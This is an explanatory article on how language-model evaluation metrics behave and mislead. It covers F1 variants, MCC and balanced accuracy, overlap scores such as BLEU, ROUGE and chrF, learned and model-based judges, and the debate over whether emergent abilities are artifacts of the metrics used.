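A very small class can have a large effect on a macro average. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' diagnoses with those of doctors for 9,923 inpatients. GPT-4.0 scored higher than the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus on weighted F1, 0.881 to 0.873, but lower on macro F1, 0.655 to 0.712. One category had only 8 patients but counted as much towards macro F1 as mood disorders, which had 3,646. Without that category, the reported macro F1 was 0.821 for GPT-4.0 and 0.806 for GLM-4-Plus. However, removing one of the study's 11 categories can raise an average of 0.655 to about 0.72 at most, so something else in the calculation probably changed as well.

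The choice between micro and macro F1 does not always matter much. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) had 46 models decide which of 29 conditions each of 380 patients had. Micro and macro F1 ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. For a few models, it mattered far more whether unusable answers counted as errors. Qwen 1 14B gave no usable answer 65% of the time, and its F1 was 58.7% when those cases were excluded but 5.4% when they were counted as errors.

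### How the share of harmful comments changes F1

A model's F1 depends on how common the positive class is in the test set, known as its prevalence. Let p be the share of comments that are harmful, r the model's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless comments that it flags. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

F1 = 2pr / (pr + (1 − p)f + p)

For model B, r is 0.80 and f is 60/950, or about 6.3%. If both stay the same and only the mix of comments changes, the results are:

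| Share harmful | Model B's precision | Model B's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Test sets often contain a much larger share of harmful text than a platform's real traffic because rare cases are expensive to collect. A model with an F1 of 0.86 on a test set that is half harmful could therefore score only 0.20 on real traffic, even if it classifies both harmful and harmless comments just as accurately.

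Paschalides and colleagues used four test sets in which the share of hateful texts ranges from 24% to 69%. They therefore chose macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, but macro F1 still depends on that share. BART, an older language model they included for comparison, had a macro F1 of 0.196 on the set with the smallest share of hateful texts, then 0.237, 0.355 and 0.407 as the share rose. Flagging every text as hateful would give 0.196, 0.236, 0.355 and 0.407. BART seems to have done almost exactly that on all four sets, so its score doubled only because the mix of texts changed.

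On the set where 24% of texts are hateful, flagging nothing would score 0.431. A small Qwen model that flagged almost everything scored 0.220. Neither separates hateful texts from the others, so the difference in scores reflects only which class is larger.

### True negatives and the alternatives to F1

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives. Powers gives this as one of several reasons to avoid F1 in most settings. Another is that F1 can reward guessing when the positive class is common. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb the rest. A program that always labels it a noun has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, although it never tells the two uses apart. Powers found in practice that developers could raise a system's F-score by making it guess.

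In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, Qwen 1.5 0.5B answered yes to practically everything, so it found every condition, but only 15.1% of its yes answers were right (its precision). Qwen 2 VL 2B found only 7.5% of the conditions, with a precision of 90.6%. Their F1 scores were 26.3% and 13.9%, and their accuracies, worked out from the published figures, were about 15% and 86%. Neither model is much use, but Qwen 1.5 0.5B has the higher F1 even though its answers provide no information about any patient.

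Two common alternatives use all four counts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the model's flags and the true labels:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only if a model does well in all four groups. On the 1,000 comments, the metrics compare as follows (MCC is formally undefined if a model flags everything or nothing, and testers usually set it to 0):

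| | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (flags nothing) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model B (flags 100, 40 correctly) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Model C (flags 25, 20 correctly) | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Flags everything | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Model B scores much higher than model C on balanced accuracy but slightly lower on MCC. Of the four metrics, only balanced accuracy stays the same when the share of harmful comments changes. Model B's MCC, for example, rises from 0.54 to 0.74 on the test set where half the comments are harmful.

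Collot and colleagues argue for using balanced accuracy to choose a "judge", a model that grades other models' responses. Suppose a share x of a chatbot's responses break a rule. A judge with recall r and false-alarm rate f will flag a share rx + f(1 − x) of the responses on average. If two chatbots' true rates of rule-breaking differ by d, the judge will measure a difference of (r − f) × d on average. The factor r − f, called Youden's J, always ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy.

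In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. An eager judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while a cautious one caught 47 and raised 69. The cautious judge had higher accuracy and a higher F1 (0.47 versus 0.45), but the eager judge had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75). If two chatbots' true rates of rule-breaking differed by ten points, the measured difference would be 6.1 points with the eager judge and 4.9 with the cautious one. But the eager judge's false alarms also add random noise, so its practical advantage is smaller than that gap suggests.

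They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had recall and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many were no better than guessing. Real candidates are usually better, so the gaps between the metrics might be different for them.

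F1 ignores true negatives, which is defensible because they are sometimes irrelevant. Hand and colleagues give as examples document search, where nobody cares how many irrelevant documents stayed out of the results, and fraud detection, where the number of ordinary transactions can be enormous. They consider F1 less suitable for medical diagnosis, where it also matters that healthy people get the right result. Powers also accepts that F1 is not unreasonable if only one class is of interest.

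Because F1 ignores true negatives, adding easy negatives also doesn't inflate it. If the platform adds 9,000 obviously harmless comments to the test and model B flags none of them, its accuracy rises from 93% to 99.3%, while its F1 stays at 0.53.

Balanced accuracy can also stay high when F1 shows a problem. If only 1% of comments are harmful and model B's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, its balanced accuracy is still 0.87, but about 89 of every 100 comments it flags are harmless. Precision, at 0.11, is more informative for the people who review those flags. F1 is also low, at 0.20, because it depends partly on precision.

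## Word-overlap scores for free-text answers

A model can translate a sentence, summarise an article or answer a question in many different ways, and several may be equally good. Exact match marks nearly all of them wrong because few are identical to the reference answer. An overlap metric gives partial credit based on how many words or word sequences the output shares with a reference text.

### Token F1

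The best-known version of token F1 comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Its scoring rule drops punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", then counts the words that the reply and the reference answer have in common, in any order. This is the usual F1 formula with shared words as the true positives:

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference answer)

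If an item has several reference answers, the reply is compared with each one and gets the highest F1. The score is the average over all items. The SQuAD paper calls this "macro-averaged" F1, but the average is over questions, not classes.

Suppose the question is when the Second World War ended in Europe, and the reference answer is "May 1945". The last column shows a looser rule that only checks whether the reply contains the reference answer.

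| Reply | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Contains "May 1945" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1945 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | 1 |
| It ended on 8 May 1945 | 0 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| May 1944 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second and third replies both score 0.5, although the second is correct and the third is wrong. The second loses credit for its four extra words, while the third gets half credit for "May" because token F1 gives every word the same weight. A correct reply that contains all n words of the reference answer and k others has an F1 of 2n / (2n + k). With ten extra words, a reply containing "May 1945" therefore scores 0.29, below the 0.5 for "May 1944".

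This puts wordy models at a disadvantage. For example, a terse model might answer 100 questions of this kind with just a month and a year and get 60 right. A wordy model might answer the same questions in six-word sentences like the one in the table and get 90 right. In this example, both models' wrong answers have the right month and the wrong year.

| | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains the reference answer |
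|---|---|---|---|
| Terse model, 60 correct | 60% | 80.0% | 60% |
| Wordy model, 90 correct | 0% | 47.5% | 90% |

The wordy model answers more questions correctly, yet it scores 32.5 points lower on token F1 and gets zero on exact match. A tester could remove most of the problem by telling both models to reply with only the date, but the score would then also depend on how well each model follows that instruction.

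The "contains" rule ranks these two models correctly, but it gives full credit to "May 1944 or May 1945" and none to "5/1945". Long replies are also more likely to include the reference answer by accident, especially if the answer is a short number.

Token F1 made more sense for the systems SQuAD was designed to test, which answered by copying a few words out of a passage. The SQuAD paper also measured human performance by grading one person's answers against those of others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words. For example, one person might mark "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an F1 of 0.67. Partial credit is reasonable in this case because both people found the right place in the text.

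### BLEU, ROUGE and chrF

BLEU is a metric for machine translation that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 because human grading was slow and expensive. It uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference translation. An n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs there, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". As *TensorBLEU* (2025) sets out, BLEU normally combines the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplies them by a brevity penalty (BP):

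BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference. BLEU has no recall term, so without the brevity penalty a system could score well by producing only a few words likely to be in the reference. Testers add up the n-gram counts over the whole test set before calculating the precisions, and usually multiply the final score by 100. The documentation of SacreBLEU, a program for computing translation scores, gives the example of an English–German system whose four precisions are 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%. Its output is slightly longer than the reference, so BP is 1 and BLEU is 20.8.

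ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, is the usual overlap metric for summaries. It started from recall, because a good summary should cover what the reference summary covers. ROUGE-N compares n-grams:

ROUGE-N recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this subsequence has L words, recall is L/r and precision is L/c. Researchers now mostly report F1 versions of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, nobody based that choice on evidence, and contests from 2005 onwards used recall.

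Here are four translations scored against the reference "The talks ended in May after two years". The scoring ignores capitals and commas and uses the F1 versions of ROUGE. All scores are out of 100.

| Translation | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two years, the talks ended in May | 69.1 | 100.0 | 85.7 | 62.5 |
| The talks ended in May | 54.9 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
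| The negotiations finished in May after two years | 54.1 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 75.0 |
| The talks ended in March after two years | 50.0 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 |

The first translation is correct, but it ranks first on BLEU and last on ROUGE-L, because only five of its words are still in the reference's order. The last translation has the wrong month, yet it beats the correct rewording above it on all three ROUGE scores and trails it by only 4.1 points on BLEU. Such distortions partly average out over thousands of sentences, unless one system habitually rewords more than another.

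BLEU also works badly on very short texts. "May 1945" contains no three-word or four-word sequences, so two of the four precisions don't exist.

Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015 for scoring translations. It is particularly useful for languages whose words take many forms. It compares runs of one to six characters and averages the precisions and the recalls over the six lengths. It then combines the two averages with the F-beta formula, normally with β = 2. In Hausa, "littafi" means "book" and "littattafai" means "books". If a translation uses the singular where the reference has the plural, BLEU gives no credit for the word. chrF gives it 0.38, from an average precision of 0.62 and an average recall of 0.35. A variant, chrF++, also compares single words and pairs of words.

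These metrics use different scales. The English–German output with a BLEU of 20.8 scores 52.0 on chrF and 49.0 on chrF++, so a reader who overlooks the "++" could mistake the 49.0 for a three-point drop in chrF. The metrics can also disagree about whether two systems differ. In another example from the documentation, one system leads another by 0.1 BLEU points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31), and by 0.4 chrF points, which probably isn't (p = 0.02).

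### How one name came to cover several metrics

Two papers that both report "BLEU" may have used different metrics. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much this mattered by re-scoring the outputs of one system from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in 12 translation directions. Post changed only how the software split the translations and references into words, for example whether "rich-text" counted as one word or several. Three of the directions:

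| Splitting rule | English–Russian | English–Turkish | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, a common translation toolkit | 33.3 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| Moses, with compounds split | 33.3 | 18.7 | 31.7 |
| Official WMT script | 32.0 | 19.9 | 33.0 |

Scores for identical translations differed by up to 1.8 points, and by about one point on average. Many papers at the time claimed smaller improvements. A fixed correction would not have helped, because the official script raised the German–English score and lowered the English–Russian one.

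Other choices had similar or larger effects. Ignoring capital letters raised the German–English score under the official script from 33.0 to 34.2. The same system's English–Finnish score was 22.04 with one reference translation per sentence and 25.25 with two, because a second reference gives the output more n-grams to match. Post also simulated an easy mistake, replacing rare words with a placeholder in the references as well as in the output, which raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

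Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, and could not determine them for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Even the test set could be ambiguous, since the 2014 English–German set existed in versions of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Post re-scored only one system, so the experiment measures how much a score can change, not how many published rankings were wrong.

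ROUGE had the same problem. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used it. Most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores, and differences in scoring procedure were common. Many also used software with bugs that produce incorrect ROUGE scores. Few named their software, so readers usually can't tell which scores are wrong. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark in which models write about cited papers, switched from one ROUGE package to another, and its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about three points. This was mainly because the second package reduced words to their stems by default, so that "talks" matched "talk".

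This could considerably affect summarisation research. In the survey of evaluation practices, every 2021 paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric.

### The SacreBLEU signature

Post's remedy was to stop researchers from preparing the reference translations themselves. SacreBLEU downloads standard test sets, takes ordinary text as input and splits it into words by its own rules. It also prints a signature that records the settings:

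`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | Each sentence has one reference translation |
| case:mixed | Capital letters count |
| eff:no | The formula always uses n-grams of up to four words, even for very short texts |
| tok:13a | The software splits words by the standard WMT rule |
| smooth:exp | The method for n-gram lengths without any matches |
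| version:2.0.0 | The version of SacreBLEU |

In an example from the documentation, one set of Japanese translations has a BLEU of 2.1 with the standard splitting rule and 14.5 with a rule made for Japanese, which has no spaces between words. A reader who saw only the 2.1 might conclude that the system was useless, but the "tok" field in the signature shows which splitting rule was used.

Two BLEU scores with the same signature are comparable if they also come from the same test set. Post's original signature included the test set and the language pair, but the later format shown above omits them, so a paper has to state them separately.

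A SacreBLEU signature only helps if researchers publish it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that they often left it out. Some papers also compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other software, or copied figures from earlier work without knowing how its authors had split the text.

SacreBLEU has since become the accepted way to compute BLEU for publication, and *TensorBLEU* calls it the gold standard. The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics contest recommended moving on from overlap scores, but BLEU and chrF remain widely used, according to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English. WMT bases its official rankings of translation systems on human judgement.

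### Agreement with human judgement

Overlap metrics separate bad translations from good ones better than they separate good ones from each other. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with experts' ratings of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. On one text, translation quality varied widely, and the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for chrF++ and 0.42 for BLEU. On another, nearly all the translations were good (mean rating 95.2, standard deviation 4.8), and both correlations were about zero. A few very bad translations can therefore make a metric look reliable. The second text is probably the better guide to comparisons between leading models, which rarely fail completely in widely used languages.

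Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on translation from English into two West African languages. For Hausa, the results of the three strongest were:

| Model | BLEU | chrF++ | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.75 | 40.39 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.19 | 38.37 | 4.46 |
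| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51 | 38.50 | 3.37 |

Claude had the highest automatic scores, but people preferred GPT-4o Mini (mostly shortened to "GPT-4o" in the paper). GPT-4o Mini also received 59% of the votes for best system, against 28% for Claude. One possible reason is that overlap metrics don't measure how natural a translation sounds. But the evidence is thin, because three people rated 50 sentences, while the automatic scores come from 2,500. On a sample of 10,000 sentences, Claude led GPT-4o Mini by only 0.41 BLEU points.

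Adjovi and colleagues conclude that BLEU and chrF++ agree perfectly with people for Fongbe and only weakly for Hausa, but their own rankings contradict this. For Fongbe, people ranked GPT-4o Mini second and Claude third, while both metrics reversed that order. The rank correlation is therefore 0.5, not the reported 1.0, which is the same as BLEU's correlation for Hausa. The swap means little, since the two models' human ratings were 1.05 and 1.03. The Fongbe result shows only that both metrics ranked Gemini first when it was far ahead, with a human rating of 2.20.

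### Learned metrics

A learned metric replaces word counting with a trained neural network. COMET, one of the most widely used, takes the original sentence, the translation and a reference translation, and predicts the score a person would give. Its developers trained it on human ratings, so it can give credit for "negotiations" where the reference has "talks". Its scores usually match human ratings better than BLEU's do on the languages and kinds of text in WMT's contests.

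That advantage may not extend to other languages. The version of COMET in Adjovi and colleagues' study builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model whose 100 training languages include Hausa but not Fongbe. It also ranked Claude first for Hausa, so it did not resolve the disagreement with the human raters. For Fongbe, its results were worse:

| Model | BLEU | COMET | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
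| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.432 | not rated |

COMET ranks the models in exactly the opposite order to BLEU. The model that people clearly preferred comes last, and the model in first place had such a low BLEU score that the researchers did not ask anyone to rate its translations. Some of the Fongbe references were also faulty (one was in Chinese), which may have affected both metrics, but BLEU and chrF++ still ranked the best system first.

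Developers can also optimise for a learned metric, deliberately or not. Some translation systems generate several candidates and use a quality metric to choose one. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour these systems, and says that the official human ranking will replace the preliminary one. If a system chooses its translations using a metric similar to the one used to grade them, the grade partly measures how well the system has optimised for the metric.

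"COMET" is another name that covers several metrics, including CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, and xCOMET, which also marks the errors it finds. Each version has different trained weights, so researchers need to report the exact version with a COMET score, just as they need to report the signature with a BLEU score.

### Grading by a language model

A tester can also give a language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask whether the reply is correct. A competent judge model would accept "It ended on 8 May 1945" and reject "May 1944". This method solves the main problem of token F1 and works for answers with no fixed wording.

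The evidence from translation is more mixed. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie and colleagues (2025) report that large language models did best at scoring whole systems, but simpler metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual segments, usually a sentence or short passage. A judge can be unreliable on single sentences and still rank systems well, because many of its errors cancel out over a large test set. Finding exactly where an error occurs is harder still. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic graders reached an F1 of 9–13% on this task, compared with 47% for human annotators.

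The judge model and its prompt are both part of the metric, because changing either can change the score even when the outputs stay the same. For example, two valid prompts could produce different verdicts on the reply "It ended on 3 May 1945", which has the right month and year but the wrong day. If the prompt asks whether the reply agrees with the reference answer, the judge would probably accept it. If the prompt says to reject any false detail, the judge should reject it.

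The earlier formula for judges that flag rule-breaking responses also applies here. If a judge accepts a share r of correct replies and a share f of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a scores ra + f(1 − a) on average:

| True accuracy | Lenient judge (r = 0.95, f = 0.10) | Strict judge (r = 0.80, f = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.0% | 64.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 72.2% |

Either judge ranks the two models correctly. If one developer uses the lenient judge and another the strict one, however, the weaker model can appear to lead by 78.0% to 72.2%. A tester who has people check a sample of the verdicts can estimate r and f and correct for them:

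a = (score − f) / (r − f)

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model, which may not hold if longer replies sound more convincing. Suppose the lenient judge accepts 10% of a terse model's wrong replies but 30% of a wordy model's. If their true accuracies are 80% and 75%, the terse model scores 78.0% and the wordy one 78.8%. This bias towards long replies is the opposite of token F1's. A human check therefore needs to cover replies from each model, so that r and f can be estimated separately for each.

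Companies also update and withdraw the judge models they offer online, so a later run with the same prompt may produce different verdicts. Testers who keep the tested models' replies can re-score them all with one new judge, which avoids mixing verdicts from two versions. The old verdicts are worth storing too, since they may be impossible to reproduce once the old judge is gone.

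## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Under exact match, a model that gets four of a sum's five digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. A metric with partial credit gives the first model a higher score. Exact match can also make steady improvement from one model to the next look like a sudden jump, and researchers disagree about how many of the jumps in language models' scores have this cause.

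### Accuracy and errors per token

Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens:

| p | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
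| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 1.5 errors per answer and adds 30 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only 0.5 errors but adds another 26 points. A small reduction in errors per answer raises accuracy by p^(L−1) times that reduction. This factor is 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.96 at p = 0.99, so the same reduction adds about 15 times as much accuracy to a good model as to a poor one.

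The formula for expected errors holds even if errors are related, but p^L assumes that getting one token right doesn't change the chance of getting the others right. In practice errors often cluster, since a model that misreads a question may get most of the answer wrong. With five tokens and p = 0.8, accuracy could be as high as 0.80, if all the wrong tokens fall in one fifth of the answers, or as low as 0, if every answer contains exactly one wrong token.

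The two metrics can therefore rank models differently. Suppose model 1 gets 80 of 100 five-digit sums right and every digit wrong in the other 20. Model 2 gets 40 right and one digit wrong in each of the other 60. Model 1 scores higher on exact match, 80% to 40%, but it gets 100 digits wrong, while model 2 gets only 60 wrong.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their examples, scores stay near guessing level up to a certain model size and then rise well above it. Such jumps matter for safety because a dangerous ability could also appear without warning.

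One well-known example is three-digit addition. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, quote accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer had three tokens and the errors were independent, p would be the cube root of the accuracy:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Implied p | Implied wrong tokens per answer |
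|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 0.22 | 2.35 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Accuracy rises by about 6 points for each doubling in size between the two smaller models and by about 19 points between the two larger ones, so progress seems to speed up. The implied number of errors falls by 0.58 per doubling between the smaller models and by 0.40 between the larger ones, so on that measure progress slows slightly. The jump in accuracy also looks bigger because there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

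Wei and colleagues already suspected that exact match could hide gradual gains. For six tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct token. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near zero or at guessing level. They still considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right throughout. Scores on three text-writing tasks jumped under every available metric, including some that give partial credit.

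### The experiments of 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general argument. They start from the finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so accuracy on an answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). If the loss on each token falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 2% to 14% to 37%, while the expected number of errors falls from 2.8 to 1.6 to 0.9. They also blame small test sets, on which a low accuracy can't be distinguished from zero, and the small number of large models.

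They tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the reference answer. Under this metric, performance improved smoothly with model size.

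Next, they generated more test questions. A 100-item test can't measure an accuracy below 1%, so a model that answers one in 500 items correctly will usually score zero. With more items, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and a list of emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had compiled by hand. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of them. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics,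 and the jumps did not appear under most of the other metrics.

Multiple-choice answers can consist of a single letter, so p^L does not explain jumps there. The explanation in this case is that accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. For one item it is

Brier score = sum over all options of (y − q)²

where q is the probability that the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If the probability of the correct option on a two-option item rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the item goes from wrong to right, but its Brier score only improves from 0.52 to 0.48. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in multiple-choice accuracy. Under the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

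Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. In networks that compress and rebuild pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks got gradually better at recognising handwritten characters, but showed a jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right. A metric alone can therefore create a jump, but this does not show that the jumps in language models arose the same way.

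### Replies to the argument

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. As models grow, their chance of getting each token right improves smoothly.
2. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy can turn smooth improvement into a jump.
3. The jumps disappear when researchers re-score the outputs with a smoother metric.
4. The jumps therefore come from the metric and not from sudden changes in the models.

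The arithmetic behind step 2 is sound, and results on the larger test sets support it. Berti and colleagues object that the plot of those results uses a logarithmic axis, which makes the curves look smoother than they are. For longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. Berti and colleagues are right that this is a big change for anyone who uses the model, but p^L predicts such a rise, so it is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Their complaint that nobody tested statistically how well the formula fits is harder to answer, especially with only four models.

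Most of the dispute concerns step 3. Berti and colleagues question whether token edit distance measures arithmetic skill at all. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000, while 9999 is three edits away but wrong by only 275. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to the size of a numerical error. It may still be a reasonable guide to whether a model is learning to add, because a model that writes 2724 has three of the four columns right.

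They also criticise a second analysis of BIG-Bench, which looked for jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next. The cutoff for a jump was 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. This is a fair criticism of the cutoff, but it does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from the list compiled by hand.

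Wei and colleagues found jumps under every metric on three tasks, but these tasks are weaker counterexamples than they seem. Some of the metrics are BLEU and ROUGE, which both fell sharply in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues when the error rate per token rose only slightly. BLEU gives partial credit, but it behaves somewhat like p^L because it multiplies four precisions together.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raise a stronger objection, that a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that knows nothing and always gives A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that knows nothing and gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Only a score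 below 0.75, the guessing level, indicates knowledge. When they compared the LaMDA results on the four tasks with the guessing level, only the largest model did better, assuming (as they suspect) that the published scores were divided by the number of options. The smooth curves would then mostly show the smaller models approaching the guessing level.

Cross-entropy loss has a similar weakness, because a lower loss on the correct option is not progress on the task if the wrong options become more probable too. Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, and separated only at the size where accuracy began to rise.

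Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese, scores stayed at guessing level until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and neither was better than guessing until the loss reached the same threshold. This is good evidence that a smooth metric does not always give early signs of an ability. It is weaker evidence that the ability arrives suddenly, because performance improved gradually once the loss fell below that threshold.

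### Sudden changes in continuous measures

Later work challenges step 1, the assumption that the underlying improvement is smooth. An average loss over a huge body of text can fall smoothly even if individual skills appear abruptly, because they appear at different times.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others badly. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually.

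Researchers usually train only one model of each size, which can make a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a jump. Suppose successful models score 95%, failed ones score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores are 14%, 32%, 59% and 86%, but a researcher with one model per size might see 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found two clusters on MMLU after resetting the last layers of a small Qwen model in 80 random ways and training each version further. The MMLU result is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the models in the lower cluster mainly failed to answer in the multiple-choice format.

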